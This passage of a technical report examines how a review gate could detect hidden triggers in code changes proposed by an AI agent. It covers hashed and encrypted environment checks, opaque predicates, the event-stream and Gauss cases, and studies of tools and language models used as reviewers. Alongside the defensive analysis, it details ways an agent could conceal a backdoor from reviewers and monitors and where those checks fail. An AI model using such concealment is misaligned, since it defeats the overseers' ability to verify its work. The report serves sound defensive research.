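and a reviewer with the list can test them all in about 13 seconds. If there were a billion host names in the world, an outsider would face 10²⁷ combinations, and the search would take about 3 billion years. The construction protects a program against outsiders, and the gate's reviewer is an insider.

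A reviewer can also guess a combination of user name, address and time. For a company with 40 accounts and 2,000 addresses, covering every second of the coming year means testing 2.5 × 10¹² combinations, which takes about four minutes.

The insider does well because the program has to find the key itself, using only what it can observe in production and within the time its author is willing to wait. A reviewer with the same observations can repeat that search, at worst once for each machine. Slow hash functions are therefore of limited use, since they slow down the program as well as the reviewer.

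The agent had to know the value when it wrote the proposal, which gives the reviewer another clue. This rules out values that the agent could not have predicted, such as the random name that a container (a lightweight virtual machine) gets each time it starts. The most likely candidates are values that the agent had already seen, and many companies log everything their agents read. For malware, Sharif and colleagues similarly recommend recording a program's network traffic and other interactions along with the program itself, because the recording may contain the right value.

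The list of guesses should include the names of the gate's own test machines. A condition such as "the host name is not test-07" stores the hash of a name the company already knows. A reviewer who matched that hash would learn that the change behaves differently outside the sandbox.

A hashed check needs an exact match, so each candidate must include every character of the original value, even an invisible line break at the end. Reusing the program's own code to read and hash each candidate, in place of the real environment, is safer than writing a new version of the test. The reviewer can do this without running the branch that the check guards.

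A production secret such as an access token may be a random 128-bit value that nobody can guess, but the company stores it and can test it like any other candidate. Giving all such secrets to the reviewer, which may be an AI model, would create a new risk. The company could instead hash each secret where it is stored and report only whether the result matches the hash in the proposed change.

### A key that anyone could look up

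The event-stream case shows that guessing can work even for outsiders, if the right value is on a public list. In September 2018 a new maintainer added a dependency called flatmap-stream to event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, and a malicious version of that dependency appeared the following month. *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), by npm, the company that ran the package registry, explains that the code read encrypted data from a file disguised as test material. The code then read the description of the application using the package from an environment variable set by npm's software, and tried that description as the decryption key. In almost every application this failed and nothing happened.

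The description that worked belonged to Copay, a bitcoin wallet. The decrypted code altered the release version of the app to steal the account details and private keys of customers with more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 units of Bitcoin Cash. Copay later confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 contained the code.

According to Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018), a GitHub user called maths22 recovered the key, "A Secure Bitcoin Wallet", by trying the descriptions of npm packages. The code showed what kind of value served as the key and the registry listed the candidates, so maths22 did not need to know who the target was. Even a million descriptions would be a tiny search compared with those in the table above. A reviewer at Copay would have had an easier job, since the first description to try would have been the company's own.

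The decrypted code then decrypted a second block. Such layers add little work if the reviewer can open them one at a time. Two layers with 5,000 candidates each need at most 10,000 guesses, because the reviewer can see when the outer layer has opened. A single key made from both values could need 25 million guesses, which is still not many.

Noticing that there was something to guess was harder. Other software had been downloading the malicious code for more than three weeks when a developer reported an odd warning about an outdated decryption function. Users took three more weeks to trace the cause to flatmap-stream. Snyk thinks the code would probably have stayed undiscovered for a long time without the warning. A gate that checks every diff should detect an encrypted block sooner, if it also checks the dependencies.

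### Gauss

Guessing has so far failed against Gauss, spyware from 2012. Files that Gauss left on USB sticks contained three encrypted sections and an encrypted resource, which appeared to be the real payload. *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes the environment check in detail.

The program starts with the machine's search path, the list of folders where Windows looks for programs. It adds the names of certain folders under Program Files, where most installed software is kept. It then forms every pair from the combined list, adds a salt to each pair, computes the MD5 hash and hashes the result another 10,000 times. If the final hash matches the stored one, the program uses the same pair with a second salt to make the decryption keys.

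On an infected machine with 50 entries in the list, there are 2,500 pairs to test. This takes about 25 million hashes, which an ordinary processor can compute in seconds. Kaspersky's analysts did not have the right machine, so they tried millions of combinations of known names. When none worked, they published the hashes, the salts and the beginning of each encrypted section and asked the public for help. The four published variants had different salts, so a table of hashes computed for one would have been useless against the others.

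The 10,000 repetitions reduce a rate of 10 billion hashes a second to a million pairs a second. At that rate, one card could still test every pairing of a million search-path entries with a million folder names in only about 12 days. The bigger problem is probably that nobody outside the target knows which names to try. The program considers only folders under Program Files whose names begin with a character that comes after "z" in the computer's ordering. Kaspersky took this to mean that the attackers were looking for a particular program, with a name in a script such as Arabic or Hebrew or starting with a symbol such as "~". Search-path entries can also contain a person's user name, as one of Kaspersky's test examples does.

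Even with better tools, nobody seems to have decrypted the Gauss payload. Softpedia's *Hashcat Releases Tool for Cracking Encrypted Payload of the Gauss Malware* reports that Jens Steube, hashcat's creator, released a program built for this search. *What ever happened with Gauss?* (abc882, 2020), posted on hashcat's forum in April 2020, asked whether anyone had succeeded, and the thread shows no reply. Kaspersky's appeal was still online in September 2026, and there appears to be no public report of a solution. This is fairly weak evidence that the payload remains unread because, as abc882 suggested, someone may have opened it and kept quiet.

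An administrator at the targeted organisation could probably have decrypted the Gauss payload quickly by running the check on each machine. Gauss is therefore a poor guide to what a review gate would face if an agent keyed a payload to the company's own software. It is much more relevant when the value comes from somewhere the reviewer cannot see.

### Values that the reviewer cannot list

A hidden value that lies in the future can still be easy to guess. A reviewer can easily list every date in the next ten years, or the next few hundred names in a numbered series of servers. Guessing is difficult when the value is one that nobody can predict.

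Riordan and Schneier apply their double hash to a program that watches a public newsgroup for one particular message. An analyst can see which newsgroup the program watches and what it does with each message, but cannot make the key until someone posts the right message. The same would apply to an agent that reads email, web pages or comments from users. A single common word would be easy to guess, but a message of five words chosen at random from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10²⁰ possibilities. Trying them all would take about 300 years at the assumed rate, and a random string can take far longer.

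Sometimes the value exists at the time of the review, but someone else holds it. MITRE ATT&CK's examples include a component of the Winnti malware that takes its decryption key from the command that starts it, so whoever types the command has the key.

The secret needed for decryption can also be held on an outside server. In one of Riordan and Schneier's time-based constructions, the server publishes an encryption key for each future date and releases the matching decryption key only when that date arrives. The author encrypts the payload with the published key and never has to contact the server. Trying every date doesn't help the reviewer, because the program needs the server's secret key for that date. In another of their constructions, the server could compute the key for a single program under a court order, so requesting the key from the server's owner may be the reviewer's best option.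 Asghar and colleagues add that a server which gives its key to every machine offers no lasting protection, since an analyst can run the program and let it fetch the key. The server is an obstacle only if its owner can choose when, or to whom, it releases the key.

Digital signatures cause a similar problem. Only the holder of a private key can produce a signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. Suppose a proposed change makes the agent follow any instruction signed with a certain private key. The reviewer can read the public key in the diff and see how the check works, but cannot feasibly produce an instruction that passes. The change may contain no payload to decrypt, because the instruction can arrive with its signature.

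In all these cases, a failed search gives little evidence about what the change will do later, unless the reviewer has tried every value the check could read in production. If the check reads only the host name and the reviewer has tried every name that production uses or will use, a failure is good evidence that the payload cannot run there. But if the check reads incoming messages, one that arrives tomorrow could trigger the payload even if the reviewer has tried a year's worth of logged messages.

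The reviewer can usually tell which situation applies, because these methods hide the value and the payload but not the source of the value. As Asghar and colleagues note, an author who leaves the routine that generates the key readable cannot hide which variables it uses. A gate can therefore identify the inputs that reach a hidden comparison or a decryption key, and test those whose values it can list. If an input depends on unpredictable future events or on an outside party, more computing power will not help, and the gate must cut off that input before accepting the change.

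## What is an opaque predicate, and what does it hide?

An opaque predicate is a condition whose outcome its author knows in advance but a reviewer finds hard to work out, even though every line of it is readable. It needs no secret value, whereas hashes and encryption hide things behind a value that the reviewer may not have.

Collberg, Thomborson and Low (1998) give the standard definition in *Manufacturing Cheap, Resilient, and Stealthy Opaque Constructs*. They were designing a tool to protect Java programs, which competitors could easily turn back into readable source code. They call a predicate opaque at a point in a program if its outcome there is known when the tool rewrites the program. Some of their predicates are always true and some always false. Others can go either way, and the tool uses these to choose between two differently written copies of the same code, so the outcome makes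 no difference.

Sometimes an opaque predicate's outcome is fixed only by the code around it. In *LOOP*, Ming, Xu and colleagues give the example x² − 4x + 3 > 0 and credit the idea to earlier work by Drape. The left side equals (x − 1)(x − 3), so the condition is true whenever x is greater than 3 and small enough not to overflow, but false at x = 2. If an earlier line lets only values above 3 through, the code's author knows that the condition will hold, but a reviewer has to connect the two lines to know this.

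A reviewer should ask what the context is. If it is a fact about the machine, such as the presence of a folder that exists only in the sandbox, the condition is an environment check, even if it looks mathematical. It holds in every test and may fail in production.

### The parity example

The usual textbook example is the condition "x² + x is even". It holds for every integer because

x² + x = x(x + 1)

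and one of any two consecutive integers is even, which makes their product even.

This usually still holds when a program stores integers in a fixed number of bits, as many do. When a result is too large for 32 bits, the machine typically keeps only the remainder after division by 2³². This subtracts a multiple of 2³², which is even, so an even result stays even. For x = 65,536, the square is 2³², which the machine stores as 0. The sum is then 65,536, which is even.

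Other familiar facts of algebra fail when integers have a fixed size. Ming and colleagues illustrate always-false conditions with x² < 0, but the square of 46,341 is 2,147,488,281, just above the largest signed 32-bit number, and it wraps around to a negative value. Their always-true example, that x³ − x is a multiple of 3, fails for unsigned 32-bit numbers at x = 1,626, because wrapping subtracts 2³², which is not a multiple of 3. A reviewer who relied on school algebra could therefore dismiss a branch that can run. Whether it can run also depends on the programming language, since Python's integers, for instance, do not wrap around.

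### What it does to the host-name example

An opaque predicate has the same outcome in every environment, whether test-07 or prod-01, so it cannot serve as a trigger. It can only make a trigger harder to find or understand. In the following version of the logging example, n is the number of old log files.

```
if n*n + n is odd:
    logging_level = "error"
otherwise if host_name is "prod-01":
    logging_level = "warning"
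otherwise if n*n + 3*n is odd:
    logging_level = "info"
otherwise:
    logging_level = "debug"
```

The program behaves exactly as the original did. The first and third conditions are always false, so the levels "error" and "info" are decoys. Two decoys add little work for a reviewer, but several hundred could take a long time to check. A reviewer who searched for "host_name" would still find the real check at once.

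An opaque predicate can also make live code look dead.

```
logging_level = "debug"
if n*n*(n+1)*(n+1) is a multiple of 4:
    if host_name is "prod-01":
        logging_level = "warning"
```

Collberg and colleagues use the same multiple-of-4 condition. It always holds, because either n or n + 1 is even and the square of an even number is a multiple of 4. A hurried reader might guess that it holds about a quarter of the time, and might skip the block if a comment calls it a leftover for unusual cases.

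The third use is to disguise a constant.

```
digit = 1 + (remainder of n*n + n divided by 2)
if host_name is "prod-0" followed by digit:
    logging_level = "warning"
```

The digit is always 1, but a search of the diff for "prod-01" finds nothing. This hides the name much less securely than a hash would, because the program has to assemble the name on every machine before it can compare it. A reviewer who runs the first line on test-07 and prints the result learns the name, even though the payload never runs there.

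### Conditions that look ordinary

Collberg and colleagues wanted predicates that would resist automatic tools without attracting a human reader's attention. A test of whether a 512-bit number is prime might defeat a tool, but they admit it would stick out in most programs. Most conditions in the Java programs they sampled were very simple, such as a check of whether two references point to the same object.

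They therefore proposed a predicate of that form. The program builds two separate webs of linked objects and keeps a reference into each. It occasionally adds objects or moves a reference, but always within the same web, so the condition "these references point to the same object" is always false. To prove this, a tool has to follow every rearrangement, and no algorithm can do that exactly for all programs. The drawback is that the program has to maintain data it does not need, which takes memory and which a patient reviewer might notice.

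### Constants built from logic puzzles

Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007), in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, extended the idea from conditions to constants. An opaque constant is a fixed number that a program computes in a roundabout way. Programs use constants for many purposes, including the addresses of the functions they call, so a tool that cannot work out the constants may not be able to tell which functions a program calls.

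Their strongest version relies on 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true or false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. The formula is made of clauses, each of which joins three variables, or their opposites, with "or", and it is true only if every clause is true. Three variables can form eight different clauses that use all three, and each clause rules out exactly one of the eight possible assignments. A formula that contains all eight clauses can therefore never be true.

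The author prepares a much larger formula that no assignment satisfies. Each time the program runs, it picks random values for the variables and evaluates the formula. The result is always false, which the program records as 0, or as 1 if the author inverts it. The author can repeat this with other formulas to produce as many bits of the constant as needed. To determine the constant for certain without running the program, a tool has to prove that each formula has no satisfying assignment.

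3SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving every instance would also solve many other problems quickly. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Moser and colleagues conclude that their constant can be made "provably hard to analyze for any static code analyzer".

Moser and colleagues also describe the technique's weaknesses. The formula gives the same answer for every input, so an analyst can try a few inputs and assume that the answer never changes. Mixing in some solvable formulas makes that assumption less reliable, but they accept that this variant fails against an analyst who runs the program from the beginning. Formulas with more than 200 clauses sometimes made the code 30 times as large, which a reviewer would easily notice in a change to a logging level.

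### What worst-case hardness implies

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Unless a fast general method exists, every tool will fail or run out of time on some formulas, but the formula in a particular diff may not be one of them. In *On Manufacturing Resilient Opaque Constructs Against Static Analysis*, Sheridan and Sherr describe inferring that a particular formula is hard from the hardness of the worst case as a common fallacy in research on opaque predicates.

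The difficulty of a random formula depends heavily on the ratio of clauses to variables. With very many clauses, contradictions appear quickly and a solver finishes early. Sheridan and Sherr cite measurements of one solver whose running time grew roughly as 2^(n/17) for n variables at 4.3 clauses per variable, but only as 2^(n/57) at 10. With 170 variables, those expressions come to about 1,000 and 8. Formulas with fewer variables are also easier to solve. At 6 clauses per variable, Sheridan and Sherr used a simple solver on eight processors and could consistently solve formulas with fewer than 58 variables in under a minute. A formula of 200 clauses at that ratio has about 33 variables. Moser and colleagues do not give their ratio, so readers cannot tell how hard their formulas were.

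Sheridan and Sherr then proved a hardness result for resolution, a standard way of showing that a formula has no solution. For random formulas with 6 clauses per variable, the length of any resolution proof grows exponentially with the number of variables. They also defeated their own construction with an attack that checks whether a condition is a random 3SAT formula with at least 6 clauses per variable. Such a formula almost certainly has no solution, so the attack assumes that the condition is false and deletes the branch. The attack is fast because it doesn't try to prove that the individual formula has no solution. The hardness result still holds, but it applies only to an analyst who needs that proof.

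If authors generate their formulas at random, Sheridan and Sherr put the chance of deleting a branch that could run at less than 6 in a million. A dishonest author could instead build a formula around a solution chosen in advance. Sheridan and Sherr conjecture that such formulas are also easy to solve or recognise. Because this is unproven, it is safer for a reviewer to treat the branch as unexplained than to assume it can never run.

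### Loops that rest on unsolved conjectures

The Collatz procedure takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. Nobody has proved it, but by 2009 a computer search had confirmed it up to 20 × 2⁵⁸, which covers every 32-bit number.

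*Linear Obfuscation to Combat Symbolic Execution* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2011) hides the value that a trigger checks for by adding a Collatz loop to the program. The technique is aimed at symbolic execution, the equation-solving method that hashed comparisons also defeat. The loop's starting number depends on the input, and the trigger's condition is inside the loop, written so that it can succeed only when the loop reaches 1. The trigger's author knows that the loop will reach 1, but a symbolic execution tool has to work slowly through the many possible sequences of odd and even numbers.

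The payload stays readable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The hidden value is not very secure either. In their toy example, the payload runs when an observed number x equals 30. If y is the current number in the loop, the rewritten condition is

x − y > 28 and x + y < 32.

Since y is never less than 1, the first part requires x to be at least 30 and the second requires x to be at most 30. A reviewer can find the answer in two lines of algebra without knowing anything about Collatz.

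A reviewer can also try every starting number. Wang and colleagues note that the loop ends in fewer than 1,000 steps for every starting number up to 2³¹, so at a billion steps a second, running it for all of them would take about 36 minutes. Symbolic execution was slower in their tests. They write that it would need hundreds of hours, but the two searches they report took about 4.7 and 6 hours. The conjecture is unproven for all whole numbers, but a reviewer needs an answer only for the numbers that the program can store.

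### How analysts remove opaque predicates

A constraint solver is a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, or shows that none exist. To test the parity example, an analyst uses it to look for an x that makes x² + x odd. If the solver shows that none exists, the predicate is always true. Ming and colleagues report that one solver proved the equivalent statement about x(x + 1) in 0.008 seconds. The same solver took between 15 and 23 seconds on three predicates involving division by 7, 19 or 81.

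Their tool, LOOP, runs a program, records the conditions evaluated along the way and examines them in three rounds. It first uses the solver to check whether each condition is true for all inputs. It then checks whether the earlier conditions guarantee a later one, which finds predicates whose value is fixed by their context. The last round searches for neighbouring conditions that always have the same truth value within a run, though that value can change between runs. LOOP generates an input that makes the program take the other route and checks that both routes do the same work.

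Hash functions and large 3SAT formulas can be too hard for LOOP's solver, and long loops can produce too many possible paths to check. LOOP also analyzes only the branches that a run reaches. A subtler problem is that, as Ming and colleagues found, when LOOP failed to mark a value as an input, it treated the value as fixed and reported ordinary conditions as opaque. If this happened to the host name during a run on test-07, LOOP would treat the real check as a comparison between "test-07" and "prod-01", report it as always false, and recommend removing the trigger from the reviewer's view as dead code.

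Collberg and colleagues mention a simpler method, which is to run a program many times and look for conditions whose outcome never changes. This can lead to the same mistake, because the outcome of a genuine host-name check never changes on a single test machine either. They suggest only that such conditions deserve further study, which is sound advice for a gate.

Abstract interpretation analyses a program using summaries of its values, such as "even", "odd" or "between 1 and 10". For any whole number x, x² and x are either both even or both odd, so x² + x is always even. A tool that tracks parity and considers the two cases separately can therefore settle the predicate without testing individual numbers. However, the method loses any information its summaries leave out. Parity, for example, cannot show whether a number is a multiple of 3. Moser and colleagues also describe a simpler opaque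 constant, without 3SAT, in which each of 32 rounds can double the number of possible intermediate values. A tool that stops tracking these values separately records the result as unknown, but an analyst who knows the scheme can write a summary that fits it.

Pattern libraries, which search code for known predicates, are faster and cruder. They work well against common tools such as Obfuscator-LLVM, which writes the parity test as x(x − 1) and combines it with a check that another number is below 10. In *Deconstructing Obfuscation* (Tkachenko, Suskevic and Adolphi, 2025), language models from early 2025 had mixed success reading this pattern. A library misses any identity that nobody has added to it, and number theory has many to choose from. It can also raise false alarms. When Wang and colleagues compared routines with a tool called BinHunt, it rated a quicksort routine as more similar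 to their Collatz loop than to two other sorting routines.

Instead of using a fixed list, a learned classifier learns from examples what tends to distinguish opaque conditions from ordinary ones. It can catch variants missing from the list, but it relies on resemblance and doesn't prove that a condition is opaque. It can therefore miss unfamiliar constructions and flag unusual but legitimate arithmetic. General-purpose language models have a similar weakness, at least when they are small. In *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026) found that four open models predicted programs' results less accurately after obfuscation.

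### The traces that each method leaves

The methods of concealment leave different things for a reviewer to find.

| Method | What it hides | What stays visible | What a run on test-07 reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed comparison | The value that the check looks for | The hash function, the stored hash and both branches | That this machine does not match |
| Encrypted payload | The payload and the value that unlocks it | The decryption step, an unreadable block and the source of the key | That this machine's value does not unlock it |
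| Opaque predicate | Which branches can run, or what a constant is | All of the code, including arithmetic with no obvious purpose | The disguised constants and the branches taken on this machine |

A hash or an encrypted block is easy to spot but may be impossible to open without the right value. An opaque predicate tends to be harder to spot. Wang and colleagues avoided cryptography partly because it makes a program look suspicious, and their loop added only 64 bytes to each of three malicious programs. Sheridan and Sherr doubt that opaque predicates can stay unnoticed by someone who looks for them, though they call the question open. Once a reviewer has found one, the program contains everything needed to solve it, so the reviewer doesn't need to know anything about the production machines.

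An author can combine the methods, for instance by scattering decoy branches around a hashed check. A reviewer who removes the decoys must still guess what the hash stands for.

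## How much do analysis tools and AI reviewers find?

Security researchers have been building tools to find triggers since about 2007, and several groups have tested language models on similar work since 2025. The older tools work well on conditions they can solve, but fail on a payload encrypted under an unknown value. The language models are harder to assess because most tests measure how well they explain a program, while a gate must first detect whether the program hides anything.

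### Solving for the value

In the plain logging example, symbolic execution treats the host name as an unknown, X, and splits the program into two paths, one where X is "prod-01" and the logging level is "warning", and one where X is anything else and the level is "debug". A constraint solver then supplies a value of X for each path, so a reviewer on test-07 learns both the name and the payload.

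Moser, Kruegel and Kirda combined this idea with ordinary execution in *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis* (2007). Their tool runs a program and labels the values that come from its environment, such as the time or the contents of a file. When a condition depends on a labelled value, the tool saves a snapshot of the program and continues. Later it restores the snapshot, changes the value to reverse the condition's result, and updates everything the program had computed from it. On test-07, such a tool would record the detailed log first, then return to the comparison, substitute "prod-01" and record the less detailed log. In the paper's test on 308 malicious programs, the tool reached additional code in 172. In 43 of those, it reached more than three times as much code as a single run did.

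*Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware* (Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues, 2008) describes MineSweeper, a tool built to find triggers. The analyst lists the kinds of input that might matter, such as the clock or the network, and MineSweeper treats them as unknowns. When its solver finds a value that leads to a new branch, the tool runs the program with that value so that the analyst can watch the payload. It worked on four malicious programs, including the MyDoom and NetSky worms, and took less than half an hour on each. An analyst who left the host name off the list would miss a trigger that depended on it.

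Both tools slow down as programs become more complicated. Each independent condition can double the number of paths, so 30 conditions can produce about a billion paths. Obfuscation also makes the solver's work harder. *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* (Mohseni, Baskar and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement by Banescu and colleagues in which a typical problem took a solver 7.5 seconds before obfuscation and 438 seconds afterwards.

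A single hash comparison can stop the solver. To find an X whose hash is "7c41e9", the tool has to write out the whole hash function as a formula in X. For SHA-256 this means 64 rounds of shifting, adding and mixing bits, after which every bit of the result depends on practically every bit of the name. The solver cannot work out the name piece by piece, so it has to search, usually more slowly than a program written for guessing. The 2007 tool has the same problem, because it can adjust computed values only when they depend on the input through linear equations, and the output of a hash does not depend on its input that way.

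Some tools run out of time and report the condition as unsolved. Others replace the difficult expression with its value in the current run. On test-07, that value makes the comparison false, so the tool never explores the other branch. The second result is worse for a gate because the report looks complete.

### Forcing the branch

Forced execution overrides the outcome of a condition, so the program takes the branch without the tool having to find an input that satisfies the condition. *X-Force* (Peng, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool that does this systematically for compiled programs. A forced branch often uses data that the program never prepared, which would normally cause a crash. When the program tries to use an invalid address, X-Force supplies memory so that the program can continue.

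Forced execution fails if the payload is encrypted with a key derived from the host name, because forcing a condition does not change the name that the program reads. Suppose that the toy cipher from earlier, which shifts letters along the alphabet, gets the key 3 from "prod-01" and the key 5 from "test-07". The program contains the unreadable word "ghexj", which decrypts to "debug" on prod-01. In a forced run on test-07 it decrypts to "bczse", which is not a logging level. If the payload were machine code, the processor would try to run random bytes. X-Force might keep the program from crashing, but the reviewer would learn nothing about the real payload from how the program behaved. Many modern ciphers also include a check that rejects a wrong key, so the forced run would produce no payload at all.

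Opaque predicates cause the opposite mistake. In the earlier example with decoy branches, forcing every branch would make it look as if the program can set the level to "error" or "info", although it never does. A reviewer who forces every branch therefore needs another method to rule out the impossible ones.

### Detectors built for app review

Like a gate, an app store must decide whether to accept submissions from authors it does not fully trust. Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues (2016) built *TriggerScope* for Android apps. It tracks values that come from the clock, the phone's location or incoming text messages, and reconstructs the conditions that use them. It flags an app only if such a condition is suspiciously narrow, such as a comparison with one fixed date, and the code behind it can do something sensitive. The tool detected all of the trigger-based malware in a small test set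 and raised false alarms on 0.38% of 9,582 apps from Google's store.

Samhi and Bartel later rebuilt the tool and ran it on more than 500,000 apps, in *On the (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*. They reduced the false-alarm rate to about 0.3%, but only by removing about 90% of the operations the tool treated as sensitive. They doubt the method can automatically find every hidden trigger in a large collection of apps, but they think it could help an analyst decide where to look.

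Difuzer, which Samhi and colleagues presented in 2022, learns what ordinary conditions look like and reports unusual ones that guard sensitive operations. About 99% of its reports correctly identified such a condition, but only about 30% of those conditions were logic bombs, meaning triggers with a harmful purpose. The rest had innocent explanations, and the plain logging example might well belong in this group.

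If the payload is encrypted, these detectors can still find the condition that guards it, but they cannot determine whether the branch does anything sensitive.

### Asking a language model to explain the code

A gate could use an AI reviewer to notice that a proposal conceals something, to explain what the concealed part does, or to clear the proposal as safe. Most of the research tests explanation, but a model that is good at one of these tasks may be poor at another. For example, it can notice an encrypted block without being able to explain it, or correctly explain a hundred lines but miss the one that matters.

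Tkachenko and colleagues, who work for the software protection company Promon, gave eight commercial models from early 2025 the machine instructions of one small C function. The function picks one of four short formulas depending on the remainder when its input is divided by 4. The researchers obfuscated it in three ways: fake branches guarded by opaque predicates; control-flow flattening, which cuts a program into blocks and puts them in a loop that picks the next block by number; and instruction substitution, which replaces a simple operation with a longer equivalent. They then graded how much human help each model needed, from 0 for none to 5 for an answer beyond repair.

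| Model | Fake branches | Flattening | Substitution | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 0–1 | 1–2 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 1–2 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| o1 pro | 3 | 0 | No useful answer | 5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5 | 1–2 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 1 | 4 | Not tested |
| o3-mini | 4–5 | No useful answer | No useful answer | Not tested |
| Grok 2 | No useful answer | 1–2 | No useful answer | Not tested |

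Some of the mistakes would matter in a review gate. GPT-4o wrote down an opaque predicate correctly but then reasoned as if it could be false. DeepSeek R1 mistook the fake branches for a loop that ran exactly ten times, and on the version with all three techniques, it reported constants that were not in the code. However, R1 simplified the difficult expressions correctly when the researchers gave them to it separately, which suggests that a reviewer may do better by submitting code in small pieces.

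Analysts at the security company Quarkslab had already recovered the same function with symbolic execution, though this took expert knowledge and a lot of manual work. Experts with older tools could therefore analyze code that none of the five models tested on the full combination could explain.

Results from newer models are better. Mohseni and colleagues tested GPT-5, o3, DeepSeek-V2 and two Qwen models on 12 C programs, which they obfuscated with opaque predicates, control-flow flattening or both. They used a simple prompt and a detailed one, which told the model to find the loop that picks the next block, trace the variables that control it, work out which conditions never change, and then remove the dead branches. They scored how closely the recovered program matched the original in structure and output. On programs obfuscated with both methods by the tool Tigress, GPT-5 scored 81.6%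 for structure and 76.8% for output with the simple prompt, and 100% and 98.6% with the detailed one. With the detailed prompt, o3 scored 70.6% and 69.0%.

Mohseni and colleagues acknowledge that part of this improvement may come from the prompt, which showed the models typical opaque predicates and explained why their results never change. A real proposal might use a pattern that the prompt does not mention. The programs were also mostly textbook algorithms, such as quicksort and binary search. The researchers removed names and comments, but a model that recognised quicksort could still have written much of it from memory, which it could not do with a company's own scripts.

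### How errors grow

Mohseni and colleagues also increased the number of opaque branches from 0 to 40 in steps of five. On the nine simpler programs, GPT-5's output score hardly changed, while o3 stopped producing valid programs at more than 20 branches. On the three more complicated programs, GPT-5's score held steady up to 20 branches, then declined to below 80% at 40. The Qwen model QwQ-32B recovered about half of the correct output at 10 branches and failed beyond that.

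Combining different obfuscation techniques has a similar effect. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tested models on pseudocode, the approximate source code that a decompiler reconstructs from a compiled program. As the number of techniques rose from one to six, the score for preserving the program's meaning fell from 78.24% to 58.30% for ChatDEOB, a small model trained for this task, and from 74.18% to 54.62% for ReCopilot, which was trained on other kinds of binary analysis. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, scored 62.89% with all six techniques, higher than either.

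A rule-based tool can still beat language models if its rules cover the obfuscation used. On flattened code, a tool called D810 raised the textual match with the original from 27.10% to 82.96%, while the best language model reached 48.90%. But D810 could not process the combinations of obfuscation techniques, and on a set of malicious programs it performed poorly on variations its rules did not cover.

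### Tidy answers that are wrong

When a reviewer asks a model to simplify a program, the result may be easier to read but behave differently. In one of Mohseni and colleagues' examples, a function measured the height of a tree by taking the larger of two branch heights, but the model's version added them. The new version was short and compiled, so a reader could easily have accepted it.

The Promon test contains a similar case that its grades do not show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed the least help with instruction substitution and produced an elegant set of formulas without the large constant in the original. Tkachenko and colleagues wrote that nobody had verified whether these formulas were equivalent to the original. They are not equivalent, because for the input 0 the original function returns 1,968,546,174 in 32-bit arithmetic and Claude's version returns −6.

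*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* allows a direct comparison with leaving the code alone. Nobody can run the pseudocode, so the researchers estimated how well each rewritten version preserved the meaning of the original:

score = 0.55 × S_emb + 0.45 × S_jac

S_emb is the similarity between the two texts, as measured by a small language model. S_jac is the proportion of parameters, global variables, function calls and return values that they share. For opaque predicates, the untouched obfuscated code scored 69.97%. ChatDEOB scored highest, at 80.12%, but seven of the ten models produced versions that scored lower than the untouched code, including GPT-4o at 66.63% and DeepSeek-R1 at 63.08%. These seven versions were much simpler by a standard measure of reading effort but, on this estimate, less faithful.

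Neither scoring method is designed to catch a missing trigger. If a model simplified the logging example and deleted the real host-name check along with the decoys, the original and simplified programs would still produce the same output on test-07, and the model would get full marks for output. Changing "prod-01" to "prod-02" would move the trigger to another machine but barely affect a score based on textual similarity. A gate that uses a model's explanation should therefore treat it as a guide to the original diff and check its important claims against the diff.

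### What the models rely on

Names in code seem to help models a great deal. Rong and colleagues asked four open models true-or-false questions about the results of short Java programs. When a function was called binomialCoefficient, Qwen2.5-7B recognised the formula and answered from it, paying little attention to the code. Obfuscation reduced the model's accuracy on one set of programs from 76.49% to 64.01% on average. Renaming alone reduced it to 40.20%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The accuracy of the larger Qwen2.5-14B fell less, from 94.63% to 85.31%. This is a concern for a gate because a proposal's author chooses its names.

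The same researchers tried to correct the problem with CodeSteer, a method that adjusts the model's attention, the internal weighting that determines how much each part of the text affects the next word. CodeSteer first analyses the program to find the statements that depend on the input and affect the output, then gives them more weight while the model writes its answer. In a small test with 20 programs per technique, opaque predicates lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 73.75% to 63.75%, and CodeSteer raised it to 71.25%. It did not help with rewritten arithmetic or inverted conditions. Telling the model in the prompt which parts to concentrate on was mostly much less effective than CodeSteer. CodeSteer requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model from another developer usually cannot use it.

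Three of these four studies appeared in 2026, but none tested a model released that year. GPT-5 did much better than the early 2025 models, and current models may well do better still. The studies are therefore stronger evidence of the kinds of mistakes to expect than of how often a current model makes them.

### Noticing a planted backdoor

The BinaryAudit benchmark comes closer to what a gate needs. The software company Quesma and the reverse engineer Michał Kowalczyk planted backdoors in compiled programs, then gave AI agents analysis tools such as the decompiler Ghidra, but no source code (*We hid backdoors in ~40MB binaries*, 2026). An agent has to report where the backdoor is, so it cannot pass by guessing that there is one. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* lists results for 26 models on 33 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 49% of the detection tasks, compared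 with 37% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 led the ranking at first, but another model has since overtaken it.

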